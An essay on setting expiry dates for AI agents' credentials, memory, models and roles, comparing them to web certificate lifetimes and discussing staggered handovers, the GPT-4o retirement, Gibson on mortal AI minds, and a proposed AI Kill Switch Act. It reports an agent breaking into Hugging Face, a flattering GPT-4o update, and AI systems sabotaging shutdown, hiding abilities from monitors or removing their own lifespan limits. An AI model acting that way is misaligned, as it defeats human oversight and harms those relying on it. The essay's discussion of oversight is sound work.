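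The comparison with AI agents is limited, however, because short certificate lifetimes get rid of stolen keys and outdated facts but do not bring in anyone new. Whoever controls a web address can renew its certificate forever, and Let's Encrypt chose short lifetimes partly to encourage owners to automate renewal. In 2029 a bank's website will need about eight certificates a year, but it will still belong to the same bank.

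### Choosing what expires

An AI agent can have a separate end date for each of its parts. Suppose a city uses an agent to decide who gets grants for home repairs. It could set these terms:

| What expires | How often | Who can renew it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every 30 days | Software run by the city | The agent's role has not ended |
| Private memory | Every two years | Nobody | Staff first move useful facts into the official record |
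| Model | When the city or supplier replaces it | The city's own testers | The new model does well on past cases |
| Role | Every five years | A council committee | The committee considers at least one rival |

Under the 30-day rule, the agent's access expires unless it is renewed, as a website's certificate does. If the city closes the grants programme and everyone forgets about the agent, its access ends within a month. Automatic renewal is acceptable here because it depends only on whether the role still exists. Automatically renewing the agent's appointment to the role would defeat the purpose, which is to reconsider whether this agent should keep deciding who gets the money.

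The agent and its supplier should have no part in deciding whether to renew the agent's role. The agent also should not write the report on its own performance, though that will often be the cheapest way to get one. Housing officials are also a poor choice to decide on renewal, because they would have to do the extra work if the agent left. A committee that has no daily dealings with the agent will know less about it but will find it easier to refuse renewal.

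The city must also decide what happens if the committee fails to meet. Under Jefferson's rule the agent would stop and applicants with leaking roofs would have to wait, while under Madison's it would carry on, perhaps for years. The city could instead let the agent keep paying grants it has already approved, while human staff take over new applications. Repairs would still be funded, and the inconvenience would prompt somebody to call a meeting.

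End dates also affect what an agent should be allowed to promise. Jefferson's imaginary generation could bind itself for 34 years when it was young but for only one year at the end. Without a similar limit, an agent with two months left could sign a ten-year contract that its successor would have to honour. The city could require a person to approve any commitment that runs past the agent's term.

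A fixed end date lets everyone prepare, but it also lets people time their applications to reach a lenient agent. A random date prevents such timing, as death does, but makes planning harder. If an agent had a 1-in-60 chance of ending each month, it would last five years on average, yet 18% of agents would end within the first year and 13% would still be running after ten. It might be better to pick a random date within the fifth year and announce it three months ahead. Certificate software has used a similar method on a smaller scale. The IETF's *ACME ARI* (2023), a draft technical standard, recommended renewing certificates at a random time within a window that the issuer suggests.

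### When the successor is nearly the same

When an AI agent's term expires, its replacement may be a copy of it or a newer model that makes almost the same decisions. Even a rule that bans copies is hard to write, because the supplier could change a few weights and call the result new.

The city could measure the difference between the old agent and its successor by giving both the same 1,000 past applications. Because an AI agent may answer the same question differently on different days, the city would also need to run the old agent twice. If the old agent contradicts itself in 40 cases and the successor disagrees with it in 50, very little has changed. If they disagree in 200, the successor is different, though not necessarily better.

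It would be a mistake to require a minimum amount of disagreement between the old agent and its successor. A supplier could meet the target by making its model worse, and if the old agent was right about most applications, a good successor will usually agree with it. It makes more sense to regulate how the city chooses the successor. After two terms, for example, the new agent might have to come from another supplier and start from the official record without the old agent's private notes. The city would then accept whatever level of agreement resulted.

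The rule would also have to cover the return of retired agents, because an operator can restore one from a backup. Otherwise an agent could step down for one term while a stand-in held its position, then return, as some presidents have done.

### Twelve thousand posts on one day

People who hold similar jobs leave them at different times. Copies of an AI model in those jobs would tend to leave together, like the generation Jefferson imagined, whose members all die on the same day.

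Suppose a country's benefit offices have 12,000 caseworkers. If these were people with 30-year careers, about 400 would leave each year, or eight a week. If one AI model filled every post and its supplier replaced it after 16 months, a typical period for recent models, all 12,000 caseworkers would be replaced on the same day.

| Arrangement | Posts changing hands in an average month | Most in any one month |
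|---|---|---|
| People with 30-year careers | 33 | About 50 |
| One model, replaced every 16 months | 750 | 12,000 |
| Four models, replaced every 16 months, four months apart | 750 | 3,000 |
| Five-year terms, with one in 60 ending each month | 200 | 200 |

If a reviewer needs a week to check each handover, 40 reviewers can easily deal with eight departures a week. They would need almost six years to check 12,000 handovers, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model four more times. The offices could do much of the checking once, since the new model is the same everywhere. But each post has its own memory, permissions and half-finished cases, and these are where a handover is likely to go wrong.

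Staggered terms, as in the last row, reduce the peak to about 46 handovers a week. The US Senate also staggers its terms, with about a third of its seats up for election every two years. Staggering also lets the offices detect problems in one group of posts and stop before changing the next. If the new agent makes a serious error in 1% of posts in its first month, changing all the posts at once produces about 120 errors, while changing a group of 200 produces about two.

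Certificates have a milder form of this problem, because too many websites renewing at once can overwhelm an issuer's computers. *RFC 9773* (Gable) describes a standard that lets issuers spread the load by suggesting renewal times.

For AI agents, staggering works only if the old model stays available until the last term ends. If the supplier withdraws it after 16 months, every post it still fills will become vacant at once, whatever dates the offices have chosen. The offices would need a contract that keeps the model running for up to five years, which suppliers would charge for, or copies of the weights that they can run themselves. Otherwise they would have to accept upgrades in the middle of a term and choose a model freely only when the term ends. Using four suppliers limits the damage if one model is suddenly withdrawn, but the offices then have to learn the faults of four models.

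### Users who want the old model back

People may also fight to keep a model after its date has passed. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Some saw GPT-4o as a friend, and others had built their working habits around it. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get it back.

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with ChatGPT's audience that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Users organised petitions, and some tried to recreate the model's manner by giving their old conversations and instructions to newer models. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, though developers could still use some versions of it.

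The second attempt probably succeeded because most people had already moved to newer models. An organisation that wants an AI agent's end date to hold could copy this by running the old and new agents side by side for a while. It could also announce the end date when it appoints the agent, so that people know the arrangement is temporary.

Popularity is a doubtful reason to renew an agent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. An agent that tells people what they want to hear will have more defenders when its term ends than one that correctly refuses most grant applications. Still, users did lose something, and some may have been right that the replacement suited them less well.

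These attachments are easier to respect if the model holds no office. A city could revoke the grants agent's credentials and leave the model available to anyone who enjoys its company, much as Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to subscribers.

Organisations have a less emotional reason to resist expiry dates. They have tested their software with one model, and their staff may no longer know how to do the work. They will keep asking for extensions, and each one will look reasonable because the alternative is immediate disruption. Madison would have recognised the problem, since people become more dependent on an arrangement, and so more afraid of its end, every year it continues.

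### Would an end date harm the agent?

In *Synthesizing Methuselah* (2024), the bioethicist Richard Gibson asked whether designers should build mortality into an artificial mind. He considered a future system that had the same moral worth as a person and could run indefinitely with electricity and repairs. Its designers could add code that irreversibly shut it down at some point, just as ageing eventually kills people.

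Gibson first dealt with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Choosing to have one child instead of another does not usually harm the child who is born, because that child would otherwise not exist. Limiting an artificial mind's lifespan might be harmless for the same reason if it created a different mind. Gibson thinks it would more likely change a feature of the same mind, much as altering an embryo's genes could shorten the life of the person it becomes. The mind would then have lost something, and he considers the loss greater than in the human case because the mind's life would otherwise have had no natural limit.

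He then examined arguments that death might be good for such a mind:

- Without a deadline it might put everything off. Gibson replies that designers have no reason to build in procrastination, and that a changing world sets deadlines anyway.
- It might grow bored, as the philosopher Bernard Williams thought an immortal person would. It could explore new worlds, real or virtual, and perhaps delete some memories to enjoy things again. If life still became unbearable, it could choose to end it.
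- Ageless minds might use up resources that others need. But making only some of them mortal would be unjust, and doing it to all of them might amount to killing a whole group.

Gibson finds the argument from tyranny more persuasive. A dictator's death has often been a relief, and a built-in lifespan would at least limit how long an artificial ruler could stay in power. Even this protection is uncertain, because the system might remove the limit, copy itself or design a successor without one. Gibson concludes that making AI systems mortal would be prudent, but that this does not justify the harm to them, since the benefits would go mostly to humans.

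His conclusion depends on the mind having moral worth, and nobody knows whether current AI models have any. It also concerns irreversible shutdown, whereas an expiry date for a role is closer to retirement. A judge who must leave at 68 loses a job and some influence, but few people would say the law has harmed her as killing her would. If a city ends an agent's authority and keeps its weights and memory in storage, it gets most of the protection that Gibson thought prudent without the act he objects to. Deleting an agent's private memory would still pose a conflict, because it can be a mercy to the people the memory describes but might be a serious loss to an agent that mattered morally. A sealed archive would avoid the deletion but leave those people with less privacy.

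Anthropic's policy of keeping retired models' weights is similar. The company also interviews these models and records any stated preferences about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview were broadly neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who had become attached to particular models. These answers may reflect training more than any experience. Anthropic's reasons for the policy include the interests of users and researchers, the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave, and the possible effect on models' welfare, which it calls the most speculative.

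### Expiry and emergency shutdown

An end date does not help if an agent starts causing damage in the second month of a five-year term. Governments may then want to stop it immediately, and American politicians have spent much of 2026 arguing about how to do that. In July an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill.

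Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after any of these incidents:

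- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so the shutdown could be temporary.

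Like revoking a certificate, and unlike expiry, this power depends on somebody noticing an incident and deciding to act. It would never apply to an agent that did its job faultlessly for 60 years while no one else learned how to do it. Expiry would cover that case, but it would be far too slow to stop an attack on a bank. The CA/Browser Forum treats revocation and expiry as complements, and AI agents seem to need both too.

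Regular expiry could also make an emergency order easier to give. The bill directs the secretary to consider whether stopping a system would disrupt critical infrastructure, and it suggests moving the work to a backup or an earlier version. A power company that has changed agents every few years will have made a switch like this recently, while one that has used the same agent for 20 years may persuade the secretary that a shutdown is too dangerous.

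In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise it will lapse in January 2027 and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be part of the House's Democratic leadership. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes structured testing and the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

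Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the Senate blocked a separate AI shutdown bill in September. Bill Gates has dismissed the debate as premature because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and he prefers compulsory monitoring. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to setting expiry dates. It would have the US standards agency, NIST, write guidelines for tracking AI agents, identifying who built and runs them, and granting and revoking their access. NIST could use those guidelines to recommend a maximum lifetime for an agent's credentials, as browser makers and certificate issuers already do for website certificates.
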